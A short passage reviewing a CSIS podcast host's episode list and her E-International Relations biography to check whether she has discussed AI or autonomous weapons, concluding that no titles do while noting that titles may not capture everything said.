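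CSIS's *SWSP Podcast Transcripts* lists her episodes from April 2022 to November 2023, and no title mentions AI or autonomous weapons. One episode is about semiconductors, and another features a former prime minister of Moldova. Her biography for E-International Relations' *Thinking Global Podcast* lists her research areas as gender and national security, global security strategy, defence policy and transatlantic security. She may still have discussed AI in one of these episodes, since titles don't cover everything a host says.
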